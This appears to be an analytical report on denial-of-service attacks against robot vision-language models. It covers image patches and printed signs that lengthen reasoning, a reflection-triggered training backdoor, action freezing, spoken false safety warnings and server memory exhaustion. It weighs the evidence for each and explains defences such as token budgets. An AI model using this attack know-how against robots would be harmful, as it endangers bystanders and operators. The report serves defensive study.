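The consequences of a longer answer do depend on the placement. Adding the network and the queue to the earlier formula gives a response time of

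$$D(n) \approx T_{\text{net}} + W + T_0 + n\tau$$

Suppose a sign lengthens an answer from 40 to 400 tokens. The times below are invented. They assume that the onboard computer is three times slower than the edge server, like the largest gap Adamopoulos and colleagues measured for VLAs, and that the cloud processor is twice as fast as the edge server.

| | Network and queue | $T_0$ | $\tau$ | Normal response | Response with the sign | Added delay | Slowdown ratio |
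|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 0 s | 0.90 s | 0.06 s | 3.3 s | 24.9 s | 21.6 s | 7.5 |
| Edge server | 0.05 s | 0.30 s | 0.02 s | 1.15 s | 8.35 s | 7.2 s | 7.3 |
| Cloud | 0.30 s | 0.15 s | 0.01 s | 0.85 s | 4.45 s | 3.6 s | 5.2 |

The slowdown ratios are fairly close, but the robot with the onboard model loses six times as much time as the one with the cloud model. A ratio measured on a fast server can therefore make an attack look milder than it would be on a robot's own computer. In practice the gap could be smaller or even reversed, because developers tend to put a smaller model on the robot, and it may react differently to the sign.

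What the robot does during those seconds depends on which parts of its software have to wait. Gao and colleagues note that slow planning can coexist with fast local corrections, but that a target can become outdated while the model is still computing. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a robot designed to tolerate such delays. A large model in the cloud supplies planning information, and a small model on the robot combines the latest of this information with the current camera view. The robot keeps moving while the cloud is slow, so a sign that delays the cloud model would leave the robot following an old plan, and a bystander would see no pause. The developers train the small model on a limited range of delays, so it would have no training for a longer one.

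## Which attacks on availability are considered?

An attack on availability leaves a robot late, idle or unusable, even if every answer its model gives is correct. An attacker can make the model compute for longer, make it stop issuing actions while it keeps running (action freezing), trigger an unnecessary safety stop, or cut the robot off from its network or server. An observer would see much the same thing in each case, a robot standing still, but the attacks differ in what the attacker must control and in how researchers measure success.

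| Effect | What the attacker must control | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|
| Longer computation | Something the model sees or reads, or its training data | Tokens, response time, energy or missed deadlines, compared with a clean input |
| Action freezing | The image the model receives | Share of attempts in which the robot stops acting |
| Needless safety stop | A channel through which the robot accepts warnings, such as its microphone | Share of attempts that end in a stop |
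| Loss of network or service | The radio link, the traffic to the server, or an account on it | Lost or refused requests; waiting times of other users |

Only attacks that lengthen computation are reported as a multiple, such as "eight times as long". Attacks that freeze or stop the robot are reported as success rates, which measure how often an attack works but not how long the robot then stands still.

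### Longer answers with less access

Since the image influences when a VLM ends its answer, an attacker can search for changes to the image that delay the end-of-sequence token. Researchers did this to image-captioning models in 2022. The 2024 attack Verbose Images extended the method to large VLMs, using the models' gradients, which requires white-box access.

VLMInferSlow (2025) used no gradients. It sent modified inputs to a model through an online interface and observed the outputs. The survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues lists it as black-box, but the attacker also needs the model's scores for possible next tokens, which Gong and colleagues would call grey-box access.

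*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also removes the attacker's access to the scores. The attacker submits an image, reads the finished answer and uses only the answer's length as a guide. The prompt stays fixed, and the attacker may change at most 5% of the image's area.

These three attacks prepare each image separately, so they are little use against a camera that delivers a new frame at every step. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead computed one patch in advance and put it in the same place in every video frame. They argue that faint changes to single frames fade when a video model combines the frames, while a concentrated patch survives. The attacker again has white-box access, so the level of access assumed does not fall steadily from one attack to the next.

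| Attack | Access | Models | Answer length, relative to clean | Response time, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images | Gradients; the image | Four VLMs | 7.9 and 8.6 times (averages on two datasets) | About 2 to 24 times |
| VLMInferSlow | Text and token scores; the image | Flamingo, BLIP, GIT, Florence | Up to 2.3 times | Up to 2.2 times |
| VIDDoS | Gradients; a patch in every frame | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen3-VL-4B, Video-LLaVA | 3.9 to 206 times | 3.6 to 97 times |
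| ChronoPatch, open models | Finished answers; 5% of the image | BLIP-Large, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3 | 1.4 to 4.3 times | 1.4 to 3.9 times |
| ChronoPatch, commercial services | The same, with at most 500 queries per service | ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 2.3 times |

The figures for Verbose Images and VLMInferSlow come from Gu and colleagues' survey. For VIDDoS, the table gives the average under attack divided by the average without an attack. Researchers tested all four attacks on stored photographs or videos, and none on a robot.

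In the commercial results, Claude's answers grew by 38% but took 129% longer to arrive. By the earlier formula for response time, a 38% longer answer should take at most about 38% more time. Something else must account for the rest, perhaps queues, the network or computation that the provider doesn't count as part of the answer. Xing and colleagues sent clean and altered requests in random order, which makes a difference in server load less likely but doesn't rule it out. The growth in length is therefore better evidence of the attack's effect than the growth in time.

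Much of the extra text was repetition. In InternVL3's answers, the share of repeated four-item sequences rose from 8% to 66%. A standard setting that penalises repetition shortened the attacked answers by 45% for Qwen3-VL and 66% for InternVL3, but it also changed 94 and 51 of 100 ordinary answers, respectively. A change of wording is harmless for a robot if the chosen action stays the same, but the test doesn't show whether it would, because it used general photographs and involved no choice of action. Compressing, blurring or otherwise transforming the images before Qwen3-VL processed them reduced the growth in length from 111% to between 45% and 68%.

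With black-box access, ChronoPatch needed an average of 312 queries to push an answer to the length limit on the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 1,093 on the largest. An attacker on the pavement would have to prepare the image on another copy of the model or through the provider's public service, and then get it in front of the camera with its fine detail intact. Xing and colleagues altered image files but did not print any of them.

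### One patch for every frame

The VIDDoS patch suits a moving camera better. In most of the driving tests, the model answered a closed question, which normally took two tokens. With the patch in view, Qwen3-VL averaged 395 tokens on one set of driving videos, and its response time rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds.

The size of the effect is less certain than these numbers suggest. For the same model and dataset, Tang and colleagues report 395 tokens in their main results, 173 for the default configuration when testing the attack's components, and 487 when testing different sampling settings. The effect also depended on the kind of video. A patch computed on one driving dataset produced 487 tokens on another, but only 63 on general videos. The model had averaged 89 tokens on those without any attack, so the patch apparently didn't lengthen its answers there. These transfer tests used only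 one model, so they don't show whether a patch made for one model would slow another.

The patch's position also affects the attack. The patch sat in the same corner of every frame, as a sticker on the lens or windscreen would, but a poster in the street moves across the image and grows as the robot approaches. With the patch in random positions, the model still produced 104 tokens, compared with 173 when it was in the fixed corner. This is some evidence that a poster could work, but the researchers inserted the patch digitally each time, at a constant size and with perfect colours.

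They also simulated a car that asks the model for a decision at regular intervals and can't start on a new request until it has finished the last one. In slightly simpler notation, the delay of request $t$ is

$$D_t = r_t + \max(0,\; D_{t-1} - \Delta t)$$

where $r_t$ is the time the model needs for this answer and $\Delta t$ is the interval between requests. Suppose that each answer takes 5 seconds and a request arrives every second. The first answer is then 5 seconds late, the second 9 and the third 13. The delay keeps growing because the software works through every old request. If it discarded old requests and always took the newest frame, the car would still act on outdated images, but the delay would stop growing. The simulation shows how much harm a badly designed queue can add to a slow model, and it would do so whatever had slowed the model.

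### A reflection that triggers a long answer

An attacker who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor instead of computing a patch. Gu and colleagues describe such a backdoor in VLMs that plan for self-driving cars. The attacker trains the model to write abnormally long answers whenever the camera image contains a certain pattern of reflections. On other images, the model shows no sign of the backdoor.

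Like the Binghamton backdoor, this one requires access to the training and later to the scene, to make the reflection appear. But the trigger can look like an ordinary part of a street scene, so a filter that searches images for suspicious patterns or writing would probably miss it.

Backdoors of this kind are also hard to remove. The survey cites a related attack on text-only models in which poisoning less than 1% of the training data made a trigger produce endless output every time. Later safety training didn't remove the effect. Retraining a model to remove a backdoor can be expensive, but a token budget stops the output even if the backdoor remains.

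The delivery robot's threat model excludes poisoned training data, so it doesn't cover this attack. A developer who fine-tunes a model from an unknown source should include the attack in their threat model.

### Freezing and false alarms

In FreezeVLA, the attacker computes an image that causes a robot's VLA to stop acting and ignore the instructions that follow, without increasing the model's computation. Gu and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.2% across three VLAs and four benchmarks. The attacker needs white-box access to compute the image and must get it into the model's input. They don't need to know the exact instruction, because the same image works with many instructions.

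In Semantic-DoS, the attacker plays a phrase of one to five tokens that sounds like a plausible safety warning into the robot's audio channel. The language model that controls the robot then orders a stop, as its training encourages it to, and the attacker doesn't have to break any safety rule. The survey reports a success rate of up to 98.3% for hard stops. This is the best result in any condition, while FreezeVLA's 76.2% is an average, so the two figures don't show which attack is more reliable.

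The delivery robot doesn't accept spoken instructions, so this attack would fail unless the developer added a microphone and passed its audio to the model. A written warning might have a similar effect through the camera, but the audio result doesn't show how often it would.

False alarms are difficult to defend against because the robot's response to an alarm is often the right one. If a developer makes the robot require more evidence before it stops, it will also react later to a person who really is shouting at it to stop. Formal safety checks have the same problem. Gu and colleagues cite work on classifiers that withhold an answer when a verifier can't prove it is robust. An attacker can repeatedly trigger this refusal and so deny service through the component meant to provide safety.

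An attack can also keep a robot still by changing which action its model outputs. If a sign causes the delivery robot's VLM to output "wait" at every step, the model answers on time and the parser finds a valid action, but the parcel never arrives. This is an integrity attack by method, because the attacker has changed the model's answers, but its effect is a loss of service. The OpenVLA patches meant to hold parts of the arm's movement at zero were similar.

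### When the network or the server is the target

Conventional denial-of-service attacks rely mainly on volume, sending more traffic than a link or server can handle or jamming the radio signal. An attack that lengthens computation more closely resembles an old attack on ordinary software, in which a short text makes a badly written search pattern run for minutes.

Some attacks on availability target shared servers. In Fill and Squeeze, which Gu and colleagues also describe, the attacker sends prompts to a language-model server to fill the memory it uses for unfinished answers. The wait for the first token of an answer grew by a factor of 20 to 280. In the configurations tested, this pressure on memory and scheduling did more damage than long answers alone. For an attacker with an account on the server, this would therefore be a better way to slow a fleet of robots than putting up posters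 for them to read. The attack in the GateDrain study also affected other users, but through images that a small model passed on to the cloud.

A separate model that checks requests for safety can also become a bottleneck. The survey cites an attack in which crafted inputs made such checkers reason at length, raising their response time by up to 148 times. A single poisoned document could delay every software agent that shared the checker. A robot developer who adds a language model to review plans should include both the reviewer and the planner in the threat model.

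For attacks on a service, the important measures are how long other users wait, particularly in the slowest 1% of requests, and how many useful requests the server still completes. The attacker's waiting time is a poor measure. Losing the network can also leave the operator unable to see or call back a robot that runs its model on board.

### Is a frozen robot a slow robot?

Gu and colleagues reserve the term "latency attack" for studies that measure or optimise computation, response time, energy or missed deadlines. They call FreezeVLA and Semantic-DoS "availability-adjacent" because neither study showed that its attack increased the model's computation or response time. The reflection backdoor is the only attack on what they call embodied platforms that they accept as a latency attack, although they also count many attacks that slow object detection and tracking in self-driving cars. Their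 survey doesn't mention Han and colleagues' study of slowdowns caused by scene text, which measured response times and seems to qualify.

The narrow definition keeps researchers from claiming a slowdown they haven't measured. For example, a patch that confuses a robot arm may make it fumble for longer, but that doesn't mean each decision took longer. For this reason, the survey classes EDPA, the patch that disrupts the match between image and text, as an integrity attack. The definition also helps an operator choose a defence, because a token budget limits excessive output but doesn't stop an attack that makes the model promptly answer "stop".

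The word "adjacent" is harder to defend. The survey adopts NIST's taxonomy, whose standard for availability is timely and reliable access, and a frozen robot does not meet that standard. FreezeVLA is therefore a direct attack on availability, even though it is only adjacent to latency attacks.

An operator who tests only for what the narrow term covers risks missing other attacks on availability. A test that records only response times would pass a robot that freezes, because its model still responds on time but produces no movement. It would also pass a robot that stops at every false warning.

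An incident can also start in one category and end in another. Suppose a sign makes the delivery robot's model write a very long answer. The software cuts the answer off at the token budget, finds no action in it and orders a safety stop. A researcher looking at the model would correctly record longer computation, while the operator would correctly record a needless stop.

It therefore seems best to record, for each incident, both what happened inside the system and how long the robot went without a new valid action. Knowing what happened helps to identify a defence, and the length of the gap lets an operator compare a slow model with one that has stopped responding or with a network outage. Neither record reveals a robot that keeps choosing to wait, because waiting is a valid action, so the operator should also track progress towards the destination.

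### Why the factors can't be ranked

It is tempting to conclude from the table above that VIDDoS, with its factor of 206, is about 50 times as powerful as ChronoPatch. Gu and colleagues define an amplification factor in general form as

$$A_M = \frac{M(x_{\text{adv}})}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0 \in \mathcal{B}}\, M(x_0)}$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's input, $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of comparable clean inputs, and $M$ is whatever the study measures. If the attacker altered a particular image, the clean version of that image takes the place of the median. Studies differ in $M$, in the clean inputs and in the limits they set, and each difference can change the factor more than the quality of the attack does.

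Some published factors compare an attack with something other than a clean input. The reported factor of 287 for ReasoningBomb, a text-based attack, is the ratio of the model's output length to the length of the attacker's prompt. The attack made the model produce 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries did.

An attack can lengthen an answer by at most the ratio of the output limit to the normal answer length. Tang and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, and a normal answer was often 2 tokens, so the largest possible factor for those answers was 256. ChronoPatch pushed InternVL3 to an average of 1,022 tokens out of a permitted 1,024. This was a larger result in number of tokens, but a factor of only 4.2, because the model's normal answers were already about 244 tokens long.

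The clean response time matters just as much. Qwen3-VL needed 0.16 seconds for a two-token answer on one set of driving videos and 0.73 seconds on the other, presumably because it took longer to take in the second set. Under attack, each extra token cost about 0.039 seconds on both. An answer of 512 tokens would then take roughly 20 seconds in either case:

| | First driving dataset | Second driving dataset |
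|---|---|---|
| Clean response | 0.16 s | 0.73 s |
| Measured response under attack | 15.57 s | 10.66 s |
| Measured slowdown ratio | 97 | 15 |
| Estimated response at 512 tokens | 20.2 s | 20.8 s |
| Estimated slowdown ratio at 512 tokens | 126 | 28 |

A robot that waited 20 seconds would be equally late on both, but one ratio is more than four times the other.

Averaging can also inflate the reported increase in answer length. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video on the first dataset, the average answer grew from 28 to 334 tokens, a factor of about 12, but Tang and colleagues report a ratio of 67. They seem to have calculated a ratio for each video and then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to videos with very short clean answers. By the same calculation, harmless random noise made answers 5 times as long, although the average rose only from 28 to 31 tokens.

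The VIDDoS abstract gives a latency increase of more than 15 times. The results table shows 15.4 seconds of added delay, a factor of about 97, so the abstract appears to present seconds as a multiple. The survey by Gu and colleagues repeats the abstract's figure.

The same attack can cause very different slowdowns in different experiments. Verbose Images made BLIP about 24 times slower in its original test, according to the survey. Xing and colleagues ran it against BLIP-Large while limiting it to 5% of the image, and response time rose by 5%. Tang and colleagues adapted it to video and found almost no added delay. Both teams were comparing Verbose Images with their own attacks, under conditions it wasn't designed for, so their results don't refute the original. They do show that the slowdown depends on the whole experimental setup, including the model, the limits on the attack and the attacker's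 access.

Independent checks of these attacks are rare. The survey found one, a re-evaluation of four attacks that overload object detectors, and those attacks did not transfer between detector versions or sizes. Nobody seems to have done the same for attacks on VLMs. Until someone does, an operator will learn more from response times in seconds before and after an attack, reported with the hardware and token budget, than from the slowdown factor.

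## What did the test of slowdown by scene text find?

Readable text in a camera image made three VLMs take longer to choose a driving action. In a study published in July 2026, Han, Wu and Chen tested four texts on 3,000 road images. The average slowdown ratio ranged from 1.15 to 6.96, depending on the model and the text. The ratios were highest on the model they had used to develop the texts, and no text exceeded 3.11 on the other two. A printed sign also slowed all three models, but only in one indoor scene. No robot carried out a task during the study.

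### The attacker in the threat model and in the tests

Han and colleagues assume a camera-only attacker who wants to delay the robot's decisions, whether or not the decisions change. The tests match some parts of this threat model better than others:

| Assumption | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| The attacker puts readable text in the camera's view | Added text to road images digitally; printed a sign for one indoor test |
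| The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or internal signals | Used only the models' answers and response times |
| The attacker knows neither the system prompt nor the task prompt | Apparently developed the texts with the same prompts that they later used in the tests |
| The attacker can query the system and observe its behaviour and timing | Read the full answers of one model while preparing the texts |
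| The attacker cannot change the decoding settings, which control how the model generates text | Kept the settings the same with and without the text |
| The model may run on the robot, on an edge server or in the cloud | Timed every model on data-centre processors |

The threat model excludes attacks on the robot's software, model, sensors and network. Only the image changed in the tests, so any consistent slowdown must come from how the model responds to the image.

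The secrecy of the prompts is the least tested assumption. The paper's appendix gives one system prompt and one question for all experiments, so the study doesn't measure how much hiding them would weaken the attack. An attacker could probably guess such simple prompts, though. They told the model to act as a driving assistant and describe its next decision in one sentence.

### Results on 3,000 road images

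The 3,000 images came from BDD100K, a public collection of pictures taken from cars. The researchers had not used any of them to develop the texts. They placed each text at the same spot in every image, where it stayed sharp and nothing could block it.

Two of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The third, Gemma3-27B, is an ordinary instruction-following model. For each combination of image, text and model, the researchers ran the model three times on the clean image and three times on the altered image, for a total of 216,000 runs. They divided the median time with the text by the median time without it and averaged these ratios over all the images.

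They also compared one of the four texts with two controls on 100 images. One control was a random passage unrelated to driving, and the other was an unoptimised text about the driving task.

| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the texts | No | No | Yes |
| Slowdown ratio, four texts, 3,000 images | 1.81 to 3.11 | 1.15 to 2.24 | 2.25 to 6.96 |
| Slowdown ratio, one of those texts, 100 images | 3.52 | 4.54 | 16.75 |
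| Slowdown ratio, unoptimised driving text, same 100 images | 1.36 | 1.32 | 3.52 |
| Slowdown ratio, random text, same 100 images | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Added delay exceeded in 5% of attacked cases | 69.5 s | 29.5 s | 36.7 s |

The random passage made almost no difference, so the presence of a long text alone doesn't explain the slowdown. This fits the earlier point that a new sign adds almost nothing to the time a model needs to process an image.

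The texts were developed on Gemma3, so its results show that they work on street scenes the researchers had not used before, but not that they work on an unfamiliar model. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Gemma3's results as an upper bound. The evidence for transfer comes from two other models, with ratios of 1.15 to 3.11. The abstract gives 6.96 as the strongest case without mentioning that it comes from Gemma3.

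Each model also had a different text that slowed it most, and the one that worked best on Gemma3 was comparatively weak on Kimi-VL. An attacker who doesn't know which model the delivery robot uses can't pick the most effective text, so the low end of each range matters as much as the high end. Han and colleagues reported four texts partly because an attacker could put up several signs. But each test image contained only one text, so the study doesn't show what several would do together.

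The delays also varied widely around these averages. Many attacked images caused only a small delay, while a few caused a very long one. Qwen3-VL had lower slowdown ratios than Gemma3 but longer delays in its worst cases, probably because Gemma3's normal answers are shorter. The researchers defined success as a slowdown of at least 1.5, 2, 5 or 10 times, but their results section doesn't give the share of images that reached each threshold. A developer can't tell from it how often a sign would, say, double the robot's response time.

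### Why some text prolongs an answer

Text in the scene can prolong reasoning if the model treats it as part of the problem and can't resolve it quickly. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple case of this in text-only models by removing a necessary number from school maths problems, which made them unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 1,226 tokens for the original problems and 3,246 for the unsolvable ones. Reasoning models often detected early that something was missing, but they kept returning to the question and generating guesses about what the user meant.

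Easy tasks can also produce long answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that reason at length about simple problems and too little about hard ones. The delivery robot's model could write several hundred tokens about whether to wait or cross, even though the choice might be obvious to a person.

Han and colleagues describe something similar in one example. With random text in the image, the model described the street and made a decision in 115 tokens. With one of their optimised texts, it used 714 tokens. In the longer answer, the model repeatedly wrote that the text didn't match the street, corrected its answer, and then returned to the text. The researchers suggest that the model was trying to reconcile the scene with the text. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the model's written reasoning, which may not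 reflect everything that affected the answer's length.

It also fits Gemma3 less well than the other two. In the maths study, models without special training in reasoning barely changed their answer length when a number was missing. Gemma 2, the predecessor of Gemma3, even wrote slightly less, 131 tokens instead of 148. Yet Gemma3 had the highest slowdown ratios in the road-image test. Gemma3 may have answered the sign as well as the driving question. If its normal answer was a single sentence, a few extra paragraphs would produce a large ratio even if the model never got stuck rechecking its reasoning. The unoptimised driving text supports this reading, because it slowed Gemma3 much more than the two reasoning models.

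The researchers also put texts from two earlier attacks on text-only systems into the image as writing. The *ThinkTrap* texts had almost no effect on any of the three models. The *OverThink* (2025) texts gave ratios of 0.95 to 1.12 on the two reasoning models and 2.42 to 3.84 on Gemma3. According to Gu and colleagues, OverThink increased reasoning by up to 46 times in its original setting, where the model reads the attacker's words as ordinary text.

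Models may reason less about words they see in an image than about the same words in a prompt. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters when it received questions as text and 32 when it received them as images. Han and colleagues used the "Thinking" version of that model, which may behave differently, and kept their driving question in the text prompt. Their comparison is also somewhat unfair to *OverThink*, which they describe as an attack on text-only models. *OverThink* also created images meant to cause excessive reasoning, which Han and colleagues didn't test.

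### One printed sign in an office

For the physical test, the researchers printed a text in black on a white A3 sheet and stood it in an office under ordinary ceiling lights. A camera on a small robotic vehicle, 14 centimetres above the floor, viewed the sheet from just under two metres. The researchers compared the response time with the sheet in view to the time for the same scene without it, using the median of three measurements.

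| | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, relative to clean | 4.74 times | 2.06 times | 2.03 times |
| Answer length, relative to clean | 4.85 times | 2.71 times | 2.08 times |

This shows that printed text seen through a camera can slow all three models. It doesn't show how often that would happen elsewhere, because the scene, the sign's position and the lighting never changed. As Gu and colleagues point out, repeated timings of one input measure timing noise and can't replace tests on different inputs. The test also didn't include a harmless printed sign for comparison. The random text in the digital test makes it unlikely that just any printed sign would have this effect, but the office test alone can't rule it out.

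The order of the models also changed. Kimi-VL had the lowest ratios on the road images and the highest in the office. Han and colleagues suggest that its design for long reasoning makes it more susceptible, but that effect should have appeared on the road images as well, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is also a reasoning model. Because the office test used only one scene, the new order may reflect that scene more than the models.

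The test was also easier for the attacker than a street would be. At 10 metres, the same sheet would look about a fifth as tall, by the earlier formula for letter size in an image. A moving robot would add blur and might have the sign in view only briefly. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was controlled and that other signs, changing light or obstructions could weaken the attack.

Their accounts of the test contradict each other. In the ethics statement, they write that they ran all experiments offline on static road images and tested no attack on a real robotic system. But they report that the office results came from live camera input, and in their conclusion they describe an evaluation on a "real-world robotic vehicle". Perhaps the vehicle only held the camera, and they didn't count this as an attack on a robotic system. Even so, the ethics statement is wrong about the road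 images, because the office test didn't use any. The phrase "robotic vehicle" is not evidence that the attack delayed a moving robot.

### Two results for the same text

In the 100-image comparison, one text slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75. The 3,000-image test had also included this text, but no text in that test slowed Gemma3 by a factor of more than 6.96. The text's slowdown ratio was also higher on the smaller set for the other models. On Kimi-VL, it was 2.24 on the full set and 4.54 on the smaller one, and on Qwen3-VL, it was at most 3.11 on the full set and 3.52 on the smaller one.

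Han and colleagues calculated the two sets of figures differently. Suppose that $c_i$ is the clean response time for image $i$, $a_i$ is the time with the text, and $r_i = a_i / c_i$. For the full set, they averaged the ratios of the $N$ images. For the smaller set, they divided the average time with the text by the average time without it:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i c_i} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, r_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

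The second formula also averages the ratios, but it gives more weight to images with longer clean response times. On the same data, $R$ can exceed $\bar{r}$ only if the text tends to cause larger ratios on those images. $R$ is more likely to be lower, as in the VIDDoS results, where averaging the ratios seems to have given the higher figure. For example, if two images take 1 and 4 seconds without the text and 10 seconds each with it, the ratios are 10 and 2.5, so $\bar{r}$ is 6.25 and $R$ is 4. The choice of formula therefore probably doesn't explain why the smaller set gave higher results.

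The way they handled repeated runs may matter more. For the full set, they kept only the median of three runs, which discards a single very long answer. Suppose an image takes 2 seconds without the text, and 4, 4 and 60 seconds in three runs with it. The median gives a ratio of 2, but the mean gives about 11. For the smaller set, they describe using means and don't mention a median, so rare long answers would raise the average. If this is the reason for the gap, the lower figures leave out delays that a robot would experience, because a robot doesn't take the median of three runs for each frame.

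This explanation requires the same image and text to produce answers of very different lengths from one run to the next. That can happen if the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the decoding settings, but the appendix lists only the prompts. It also omits the token budget, so the highest possible ratio is unknown.

The 100 images may also have been unusually favourable to the attacker. They were a fixed subset, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. Since a few images cause extreme delays, the average delay for a small subset could be very different from that for the full set.

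Aggregation may therefore account for the gap, but the paper gives too little detail to confirm this. The 3,000-image results are the better guide to the typical size of the slowdown. The smaller set is still useful for comparing the attack with random text, because both were tested on the same images and measured with the same calculation. An independent repetition could settle the question, but none seems to exist. Xing and colleagues cite the study in their work on ChronoPatch but didn't test its texts.

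### Response times on a robot

All the timings come from Nvidia A100 processors, which are data-centre hardware that a delivery robot wouldn't carry. The times in the example described earlier, together with two more texts on the same image, closely follow the formula $T(n) \approx T_0 + n\tau$:

| Tokens in the answer | Response time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 8.2 s | 0.071 s |
| 177 | 12.4 s | 0.070 s |
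| 392 | 26.8 s | 0.068 s |
| 714 | 47.7 s | 0.067 s |

The shortest of these answers, given with the random text in view, took more than 8 seconds, so a robot that needed a new decision every second could not use this setup even without an attacker. The result is more relevant to a robot that can stop and wait for a plan, as the delivery robot might at the roadworks. The optimised text would delay that robot by an extra 39.5 seconds on the A100. If its onboard computer were three times slower, as in the earlier comparison with an edge server, the added delay would be about two minutes.

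The study measured only response times, so it doesn't show what a robot would do while waiting for an answer, which can differ greatly between systems. In simulated driving tests in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), one model kept driving and collided when its answers missed a deadline, while another never left the start. That paper recommends measuring response times on the processor the robot will use.

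Han and colleagues also didn't measure whether the texts changed the models' decisions, because they counted any large enough delay as a success. In their example, the model chose to continue through the intersection with the random text. With an early version of an attack text, it took 26.8 seconds to respond and wrote that the vehicle should swerve. A sign meant only to slow a robot may therefore also send it the wrong way, which can't be detected by measuring only the delay.

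## When does a delay become dangerous, and what limits it?

A delay becomes dangerous when the robot, or something near it, keeps moving and the module's answer comes too late to prevent harm. The slowdown ratio alone doesn't show whether this will happen. If an answer takes six seconds instead of two, a robot waiting at a kerb loses four seconds, but a robot that keeps rolling may hit something. Developers can cap the delay with an enforced token budget or a timeout, and a separate obstacle stop can prevent many collisions even if the answer never arrives. However, these protections often work by stopping the robot, which is what some attackers want.

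### From seconds to metres

In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting slack, which is the deadline minus the finishing time:

$$S = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{finish}}$$

Negative slack means the system missed the deadline. The deadline depends on the situation, not the model. Gao and colleagues likewise write that the useful response time depends on the physical process.

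In an illustrative example, a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and normally takes 2 seconds to make a decision. A sign slows the decision by a factor of 3.11, the only measured value in this example. It is the highest average Han and colleagues found for Qwen3-VL in their test on 3,000 road images. The decision then takes 6.2 seconds, 4.2 seconds longer than normal. The robot travels 4.2 metres further in that extra time unless it waits at rest.

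Suppose a barrier is 3 metres ahead when the camera takes the frame, and the correct decision is to stop. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop from this speed, so it has to start braking within 2.75 seconds. The normal decision leaves 0.75 seconds of slack. With the sign in view, the slack is about −3.5 seconds, so the robot hits the barrier long before the answer arrives.

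A token budget can prevent this if the developer works backwards from the deadline. Let the model need $T_0 = 0.4$ seconds for the input and $\tau = 0.02$ seconds per token, so that a normal answer has 80 tokens and the slow one 291. The budget $N$ must then satisfy

$$N \le \frac{t_{\text{deadline}} - T_0}{\tau} = \frac{2.75 - 0.4}{0.02} \approx 117$$

With a limit of 100 tokens, generation ends within 2.4 seconds. If the text breaks off before it names an action, the software brakes. The robot has then travelled 0.4 metres further than it would have without the sign.

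The developer could also add an obstacle stop that doesn't use the VLM, such as a laser scanner and a short program that brakes when anything is within half a metre. If this system reacts in a tenth of a second, the robot travels 0.35 metres before stopping, which leaves it 15 centimetres from the barrier.

| | Answer or cut-off after | Extra distance on a clear path | With a barrier 3 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
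| No sign | 2.0 s | 0 m | Stops after 2.25 m |
| Sign, no protection | 6.2 s | 4.2 m | Hits the barrier |
| Sign, token budget | 2.4 s | 0.4 m | Stops after 2.65 m |
| Sign, obstacle stop | 6.2 s | 4.2 m | Stops after 2.85 m |
| Sign, both | 2.4 s | 0.4 m | Stops after 2.65 m |

The obstacle stop does not help when the path is clear, so the robot could still roll 4.2 metres past the place where it should have waited and into a road. A scanner at a fixed height may also miss a trench, and a robot that has stopped in a bike lane still blocks the next cyclist.

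### Six conditions for a system failure

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether a slower model makes the whole system fail: the slowed step's share of the critical path, the spare time, existing limits, accumulation, shared resources and the fallback policy.

The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the total response time. If the steps run one after another, and one that normally takes a share $f$ of the total becomes $A$ times slower, the whole response becomes longer by a factor of

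$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

The example above applied the factor of 3.11 to the full 2 seconds. If the model takes only 1.5 seconds and sensing and path planning take the rest, $f$ is 0.75 and the decision takes 5.2 seconds. Steps that the attack doesn't slow can reduce the overall slowdown much more than this. SlowTrack, an attack on the software that self-driving cars use to follow nearby objects, made the tracking step about 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower.

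Developers can also avoid making urgent corrections wait for the slow model. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), a robot has to react to contact and moving objects 20 to 50 times per second, but many current systems rerun the large model each time they plan new movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how developers design and deploy VLAs, recommends separate slow and fast systems when a large VLM has to coexist with fast control. The fast system needs its own current view of the scene. *Leap-VLA* explains that reusing the large model's earlier output fails because short-range corrections require fresh spatial information. This design protects the robot's balance and grip from a slow VLM, but a slow VLM still delays the decision whether to wait or cross.

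Spare time determines how large a slowdown the system can absorb. With a normal response time $T$ and a time limit $D$, the robot misses its deadline only if

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

For the robot approaching the barrier, $D$ is 2.75 seconds, so with $f = 0.75$, slowing the model by a factor of just over 1.5 is enough to make the delay dangerous. If the robot had 10 seconds, the model would have to be slowed by a factor of more than 6.3, so the factor of 3.11 would do no harm.

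The output limit determines how much an attacker can lengthen a model's answer. NMTSloth, a paper on attacking translation models, found that 1,370 of 1,455 public models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. Xing and colleagues counted their attack as successful only if the answer reached the limit, so the operator's setting fixed the length of the answer in every successful attack.

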